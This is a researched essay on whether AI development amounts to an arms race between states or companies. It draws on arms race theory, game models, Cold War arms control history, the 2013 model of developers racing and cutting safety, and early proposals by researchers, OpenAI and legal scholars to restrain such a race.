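# Is AI development an arms race, and could international cooperation have prevented it?

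## What an arms race is, and three things the phrase means in AI

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power faster than usual, each largely in response to the other. The usual examples are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives and journalists have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the competition between the United States and China. Whether it fits depends partly on what those governments and their companies are doing and partly on how one defines an arms race. The answer also bears on whether governments could have prevented the competition with an early enough agreement, since an agreement that would calm two states that fear each other may do nothing to stop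 two states that each hope to win.

### What counts as an arms race

Armed rivalry is ancient, but *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) dates arms races to the 19th century, when industry sped up the replacement of guns and ships and governments felt the urge to keep pace. For most of its history, the phrase has implied an accusation. The MP William Randal Cremer used the metaphor in the British House of Commons in March 1894 to attack a "mad race" of naval spending. By 1907 a senior adviser to the German navy secretary was warning against faster battleship building, because Germany would be blamed for starting an arms race.

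Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more narrowly. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition has become a reference point for AI because Scharre (2021) measured military AI against it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. The definition covers states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend closely on one another. They are in an arms race if their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, and if their rivalry, rather than domestic factors, causes the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in a race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but they commonly require a rapid rise above normal levels, so modernising forces with a rival in mind is not enough by itself.

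### Richardson's model of action and reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the idea of mutual reaction as a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out, with x and y as the arms of two countries and the left-hand sides as the speed at which those arms change:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

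dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction rates k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. Fatigue, represented by a and b, is how much a country's existing arms slow its further arming. Grievance, represented by g and h, would make a country arm even if its neighbour were unarmed.

Take two identical countries with fatigue and grievance both equal to 1, and vary only the reaction rate. At a rate of 0.5, arms settle at 2 on each side: the rival's arms add 0.5 × 2 = 1, grievance adds another 1, fatigue takes away 2, and nothing changes any more. At a rate of 0.9 the same sum balances only at 10. The resting level is 1/(1 − k), which climbs without bound as k approaches 1. At 1.1 there is no resting level left to reach, because each increase provokes more new arming than fatigue can cancel. Two such countries that start with no arms at all have about 17 each after ten units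 of time and about 1,470 each after fifty. (For countries that differ, arms settle if a × b is greater than k × l.)

In this model, two countries can enter an arms race without any grievance between them. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, covers the case of two countries that are content with each other, so that g and h are negative. If both are −1 and the reaction rate is still 1.1, the balance point is 10, but it is unstable. Both countries disarm if they start at 9, and both arm without limit if they start at 11. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggression is defensiveness of this kind. If competition in AI works at all like this, the timing of an agreement matters a great deal, because two countries with the same feelings toward each other would disarm from a low starting level but arm without limit from a slightly higher one.

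Richardson tried the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Yearly growth rose from under 3% to 21%, and the increase followed the equations closely. But that fit rests on four data points, and Smith reports that most surveys of the literature find limited evidence for stable equations of this sort. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

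Budget figures also don't show why spending rises. Two countries' budgets can climb together because each government is reacting to the other or because each is giving in to its own generals and arms makers, and Smith cites scholars who think the domestic explanation is usually the better one. Wallace's definition excludes build-ups with purely domestic causes, but real cases tend to involve both domestic pressure and rivalry. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge University anthology, that domestic pressure can lock states into such competitions as much as geopolitical necessity does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what may be an AI version, in which technology companies invoke China in advertisements and congressional hearings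 to get lighter regulation and military partnerships. Where such domestic pressure is strong, a treaty with the rival removes only part of the reason to race.

### The security dilemma

Richardson called the equations "a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments that do stop to think can still end up arming. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Window bars protect a house without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid German coasts, cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain thought it could only be meant for attack.

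A security dilemma can lead to an arms race, but it can also have other outcomes. Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre summarises, cautions that a rival's loss of security is not bad in itself and may even deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds. Even then, arming is sometimes the sensible policy, so a security dilemma does not prove that restraint would have been wiser.

Jervis argues that the strongest force in the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. In AI, the corresponding fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. A government that believes AI could give a rival such a lead has little freedom to wait.

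### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose that each of two states must choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. Each can then meet four outcomes, and the order in which it ranks them decides what kind of problem the two states have. Higher numbers are better:

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
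| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 1 if it races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3 each. If the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a side that expects restraint does best to hold back too, since 3 beats 2.5, and it races only if it expects the other to race. This second game is the trust game, which Jervis and many others call the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit.

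A great deal therefore depends on how much a state would value being the only one to race. It might value this little because it thinks the lead would not last, or that what it is racing to build would also be dangerous to its owner. Game-theoretic models of AI competition start from these two forms.

The remedies differ too. In a trust game, it may be enough to convince each side that the other is holding back, through inspection and open communication. The worse the outcome of holding back alone, the more certain a state needs to be that the other side will do the same. With the numbers in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is above two in three. If holding back alone would bring disaster, say −5 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 93% sure. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain the other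 will hold back still gains by racing. An agreement there has to change the payoffs, with penalties for cheating or rewards for complying.

Jervis notes that two sides can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly with no fixed end, because a side that cheats in one round loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. Repetition helps less if a single round could decide the contest permanently, as people who expect AI to give one side a decisive strategic advantage believe.

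Governments do reason this way, and they can leave out the outcome that matters most. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Some scholars distrust the whole approach. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. The games are still useful for stating what someone has to believe to think that racing, or restraint, is rational.

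### Three competitions under one name

"AI arms race" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

One meaning is competition in military AI, in which armed forces adopt AI for drones, targeting, intelligence or command. This is the closest of the three to the older sense of the phrase.

The phrase can also mean a contest between states for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Here the rivals also compete for compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Often the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as able as people across nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Both lie beyond present models. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) are about this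 kind of race, chiefly between the United States and China.

The phrase can also mean a commercial race, in which companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, thinks AI competition is mostly of this kind, with dozens of private firms chasing revenue rather than two states stockpiling weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two races at once, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with hardly any control over either.

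The three overlap, since a company can sell the same model to a bank and to an air force, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A company's spending on data centres does not show that its government is arming, and a government's drone programme does not show that it is trying to build superintelligence.

### Five tests

Five questions help to tell these competitions apart and to judge how far each is an arms race.

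Scholars use "arms race" to mean a competition between states. Companies can stand in for states only to the extent that governments direct them, fund them or treat their lead in AI as a national asset.

*Do the parties react to each other?* Evidence of this would be a decision that one party would have made differently without its rival. Growth on both sides is not enough, because both may be chasing the same profits.

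*Is the aim military?* The aim will often be mixed, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre describes as closer to electricity than to a missile. A government can want frontier AI for both economic growth and its armed forces.

*Is there a prize for being first?* Past arms races had no finish line, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI has none either, because rivals soon copy whatever the leader does. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an institute for international affairs in Vienna, instead treats the contest between the United States and China as one that the first to arrive wins. Much of the disagreement is about whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is, competition in AI is closer to an ordinary race than to past arms races, and the fear of losing is greater.

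Two states may race because each would gain by it, or because each wrongly believes that the other is racing. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can itself cause the second kind, since each country sees the other's investments to keep up as proof of hostile intent. The two kinds look much alike from the outside, with the same budgets and speeches, but preventing them would have taken different measures. Credible reassurance might have been enough for states that were merely mistaken about each other, while states that stood to gain by racing would have needed an agreement that made cheating visible and left the cheater worse off.

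## 1945 to 1991: earlier attempts to stop a weapons race by agreement

In 1946, three years before the first Soviet atomic test, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to negotiate an agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. In later decades they agreed to ban biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept making in secret, and to limit missiles, which were easier to check. The outcomes differed in large part because of what each side could find out about the other and what it would have had to reveal about itself.

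### The Baruch Plan

Some people foresaw a nuclear arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. He had little effect, and Roosevelt came to wonder whether he was a security risk. That September two senior US science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years; the Soviet Union took almost five. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this period for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

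In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal for it. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that inspection alone would not work. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every mine, refinery and plant with a military use. States could keep power stations and research reactors, using fuel from the Authority. The Authority's plants would be spread across many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

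This design was attractive because it made cheating easy to recognise. No state could lawfully have its own uranium plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what such a plant was for.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed several of them. He left mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said punishment had to be swift because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

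The order of the steps mattered more than the punishments. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how only when the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have obtained the survey of Soviet resources and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared it to a card game. The Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and would have to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

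The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that ran the other way. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, which meant that the only country with bombs would disarm at once. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, thought a bare ban was worthless. In a speech reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed to the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial warfare, after which all the major states had gone on with research and built up great stocks. (The protocol banned only use, so the stocks broke no promise, but they show how little the signatories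 relied on it.)

Moscow softened its public position in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, who studied the cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that this meant much, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

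### Why it failed, and whether it could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, and that removing one would not have been enough to prevent it. American forces in Europe were shrinking, and the bomb made up for them. Many officials were also not very frightened of a race, because they doubted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb soon and expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union and thought he could catch up.

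Better diplomacy might have removed some obstacles. For example, Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, but critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They look instead to larger departures from what happened, such as Stalin dying in late 1945, or the United States and the Soviet Union having fewer quarrels in Europe and Asia.

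This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a trust game, and reassurance would not have solved it. Many American officials valued the monopoly for its own sake, and Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race much. Forty years later Gromyko said that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and knew that Truman would not either. Taken alone, that remark could describe a trust game in which neither side believed in the other's restraint.

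The 1947 case shows that acting early can mean negotiating when the leader has the most to give up. In Richardson's model, two countries have the best chance of disarming when they have few arms. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 American and Soviet stockpiles had passed 10,000. But in 1947 only the United States had bombs, so any order of steps in an agreement favoured one side. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the things that might have made a bargain possible. This is one case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side of it, so it can't show that early agreements always fail.

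### A ban without inspectors, and limits that satellites could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much closer to Gromyko's plan than to Baruch's, because it banned biological weapons outright and had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

The obvious fix was to add inspections, but the United States opposed this in 1991. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory around such refusals, and an appendix quotes a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to that history, the United States rejected both routine and surprise inspections mainly to protect its own biodefence work, even though it was still unsure whether the Soviet programme had ended.

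Missiles turned out to be easier to limit, though not at first. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused. American officials were privately uneasy too, because inspectors might learn too much about American warheads. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, without inspectors. By then, spy satellites could reliably detect missile silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited the silos and submarines.

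Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the change. They are probably mostly right, but satellites weren't the only difference between 1964 and 1972. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers that had largely gone by 1972. SALT I didn't end the race, as both sides went on to put several warheads on each missile.

Satellites alone could not verify the next agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because it eliminated all land-based missiles of intermediate range, which were small and rode on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections at almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the United States asked for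 access to one production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had by then concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations under this scheme.

The treaty did not require the two sides to trust each other. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in each country made the other less sure its rival would cheat, which made a closely monitored deal worth the risk. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the Cold War limits have since collapsed.

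### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals seldom agree to limit arms. Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its good faith by letting in inspectors, who cost very little compared with an arms race. But an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attack.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. With the discounting of future payoffs left out, the first state keeps its promise if

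(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect to make.

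Suppose an attempt has a one in ten chance of success, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The expected profit from cheating is then 4, and the watcher has to catch at least a third of failed attempts to deter it. If G doubles to 100, the watcher has to catch about 89% of them. So a weapon that seemed to offer a decisive strategic advantage would need very close monitoring.

Sometimes satellites and spies reveal enough for the two states to make a deal without inspectors, as in SALT I. Otherwise the first state has to be more open. That raises τ, but it also shows the watcher where the targets and weaknesses are, and beyond some point the watcher would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. A deal is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is below that point. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the model implies that some deal would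 always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Policymakers have often described the problem in similar terms. A CIA report of 1951 warned that the more thorough the inspections, the less the Soviet Union could hide and the more the United States would reveal. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the dockyard. They never managed to limit armies or air forces, where conscripts and commercial aircraft blurred the line between civilian and military strength, as AI does now. Inspectors could have checked such limits, but Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material had run so low that an inspection would have shown France how little a British promise of help was worth.

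Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, five years after the Gulf War, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing plots to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

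Arms control agreements are rare. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so agreements that rivals made freely are rarer still. The three settings that Coe and Vaynman examine (the interwar powers, the Cold War and Iraq) account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all spending in those rivalries, not just the spending the trade-off caused, and three settings can't show how often the trade-off was decisive.

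States also have other motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists gaining an advantage among the reasons for negotiating, alongside disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. But the weaker side would have to agree to stay weaker, and the Soviet Union did not want to do that in 1964.

### Five conditions for an agreement

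These cases suggest five things that help produce an agreement. None guarantees one, and at least one case counts against each.

1. Few parties have to agree. SALT I and the INF Treaty each needed only two. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance, an interest that a wider group would not have shared. Against this, the Baruch Plan also depended mainly on two governments, and it failed.

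2. The parties share a sense of danger. Fear of atomic war made the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, which would normally have seemed absurd, the basis of official American policy. It did not produce an agreement, because Stalin was less afraid and many American officials expected to stay ahead. The interwar naval treaties, on the other hand, needed no fear of catastrophe.

3. There is something countable to limit. Battleships, silos and submarines all support this, and the Soviet biological programme shows what can happen without it. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, since its missiles were hard to count from space and inspectors had to make up the difference. SALT I shows the cost of limiting whatever is easiest to count, which is that the competition can move to something else.

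4. Inspection does not expose too much. The INF sensor is the best evidence for this condition, and the American refusal of biological inspections in 1991 shows what happens when a government thinks it unmet. An outside body that reported only whether each side was complying might help. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a comparison of 22 cases, finds that handing tasks to such a body may matter for success when great powers are involved. Iraq counts against relying on one, because the inspectors there worked for the United Nations and the CIA got in anyway. Nor would safer inspection have been enough in 1946 if Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

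5. There is time to respond to cheating. Warships took years to build, so rivals could react, whereas Baruch feared having less than 12 months. But time is no use to a government that doesn't notice the cheating, as with the Soviet biological programme, or that notices and does nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, accuses Washington of the second failing, arguing that it overlooks violations to keep negotiations alive. Coe and Vaynman's model also counts against treating time as essential. If monitoring were perfect and gave away no other secrets, a slow response would leave the watching state no worse off than it would have been without a deal.

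## 2013 to 2019: the race is predicted, and the first proposals to prevent it

People who worried about a race to build AI had more warning than the United States did with nuclear technology, which it offered to put under international control only after it had the atomic bomb. Three researchers modeled an AI race mathematically in 2013, and from 2017 to 2019 researchers, companies and governments proposed several ideas that might have restrained one. Most of these ideas concerned companies and research groups, although politicians in Washington had begun to talk about a race with China.

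### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Their paper came out as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and in a journal in 2016. They assumed that the first such AI would transform the world, which makes finishing first very important, and that a team could finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

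Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

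The maximum µ matters because a team gives up one point of score to be completely safe. If µ is 10, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners, but if µ is 0.5, a weak team can easily win by being reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains a high µ in much the same way, as a case in which firms give up only a small part of their score to be safe.

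Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real situation in 2013, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

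s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en. Otherwise, every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

Suppose five teams have an enmity of 1 and µ = 2. If all five took full precautions, each would have a one in five chance of success and an expected payoff of 0.2. But a team that cut its safety by 0.1 would gain about 0.05 from the better chance of winning and lose only about 0.02 from the extra risk. So all five cut their safety to 0.4. Each still has a one in five chance of winning, because the others have cut just as much, but the winner now causes a disaster 60% of the time. Each team's expected payoff falls to 0.08, so all of them end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two teams with the same µ and enmity would take full precautions without any agreement.

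### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', its best safety level is its capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones. For two teams at enmity 1, the divisor is 2, so a winner with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

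If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. That isn't worth the risk if the leader's safety level is at most Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. At enmity 1, a leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

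With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

It is no surprise that more teams and more enmity make things worse. The effect of knowledge is harder to guess. Two teams that would have been perfectly careful in ignorance cause a disaster 42% of the time once they can see each other's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. (In a quarter of those races the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions.)

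But when µ and enmity are both low, teams are safer if they know everything than if each knows only its own capability. For two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

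Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries, build trust or agree to be more careful than they otherwise would be in a race. They also suggested that funders could favour technical approaches in which teams gain little by being reckless.

The model is very simple, though, with one race, one winner and no way for a team to punish another for cutting corners. It also assumes that being first is worth a great deal, which is one of the main points in dispute about AI. Later models change some of these assumptions. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual caution and mutual recklessness can both be stable at some levels of risk. The 2013 paper is more useful for explaining how a race could become dangerous than for estimating how dangerous a real one would be.

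### Promises by researchers and by OpenAI

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Two of them concern races. One covers only lethal autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2017), and a 2015 open letter had already called for a ban on these. The other, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) explained that this principle was needed because the first team to a breakthrough would take the money, prestige and market power.

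This clause was close to the advice of the 2013 paper, but it put very little obligation on anyone. The signatories endorsed a general aim but did not agree on a safety standard, so nobody could have said when a team had fallen below it. The clause also gave no one the job of checking. The AI researcher Toby Walsh called the principles "just a start".

OpenAI made a more definite promise in its Charter of 2018. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". (The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.)

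In the 2013 model, this would help by removing a competitor and lowering enmity towards the leader. But the clause bound only OpenAI, and OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. The company promised to settle the details case by case, and it did not say whether a foreign government's project could qualify. In the model, the race is most dangerous when two teams are level, and the clause offers little guidance then because neither team is clearly ahead.

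OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so it meant to compete hard until the trigger came. It expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. If other developers did the same, OpenAI would find it harder to tell when the trigger had come.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the clause doesn't appear in the newer principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. That could in theory mean a joint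 pause, which the Charter never offered, but Altman specifies no trigger and doesn't promise that OpenAI will step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

### What would make developers keep such promises

A year after the Charter, three researchers at OpenAI took up this question in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They point out that drug companies also want to be first to market, yet don't generally compete by skimping on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies faced much weaker pressure. Their customers could not easily judge how safe a complex model was, many of the harms would fall on other people, and few laws dealt with AI specifically.

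A company should then cooperate, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance that the other company will cooperate. Its payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cuts corners alone and d if both cut corners. With the trust game's payoffs of 3, 1, 2.5 and 2, p has to be above two-thirds for the company to do better by cooperating. Raising either a or b by half a point, or lowering either c or d by the same amount, reduces that threshold to one half. So trust is only one of five things that can be improved, and a fine or a lost customer can partly substitute for it.

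The commitment Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had in mind would require companies to take a certain level of care but leave them free to compete in everything else. To make compliance easier to check, they suggested that companies explain their decisions to release models, admit visitors to their laboratories and pay outsiders to find flaws. Companies could open up gradually, so that none risked much at any one step. The three also suggested joint safety research, correcting false beliefs about rivals, and rewarding companies that met standards or penalizing those that didn't.

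They acknowledged that the line between keeping and breaking such a commitment might be unclear. Self-regulation in other industries had also had mixed results. The American nuclear power industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and most observers think this works better than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. If so, that counts against relying on companies alone.

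Askell and colleagues recommend openness mainly so that companies can learn how careful their rivals are, which they need to know before they can trust one another. The 2013 finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous is about a different kind of knowledge, because in that model teams learn how capable their rivals are. But a visitor to a laboratory may well learn both. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control. Armstrong and his co-authors had noticed the opposite danger, that secrecy about capability could make it harder to build trust.

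### Plans for an international body

One argument for acting internationally is that companies can also move abroad to escape a strict regulator. Chidambaram, in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), called for one body to regulate all uses of AI. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, made a more detailed proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018 and revised it in 2020.

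The revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposes an informal organisation of governments, companies and academics, based in a neutral country. It would begin with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted to start early because countries would otherwise adopt conflicting policies that they could not withdraw without political damage. Their main aim was consistent regulation, and a dangerous race was only one of several problems they listed.

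Erdélyi and Goldsmith had sensible reasons for proposing to start without binding rules. Nobody yet knew which problems AI would cause, and states would not hand decisions about a technology with military uses to a new organisation. States also tend to guard information about such technologies, and violations would be hard to detect because weaker countries in particular were likely to lack the expertise to keep up with AI. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith also thought that strong oversight and enforcement would probably be indispensable in the long run, because AI would shift the balance of power and so make cheating tempting. They pointed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a loose arrangement that had grown into the World Trade Organization.

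AI would probably not follow that path. As AI came to matter more for national power, governments would have more reason to refuse the organisation binding powers, just when it began to need them. Governments can accept binding trade rules more easily, because a country that loses a trade dispute doesn't usually fear that its rival will dominate it.

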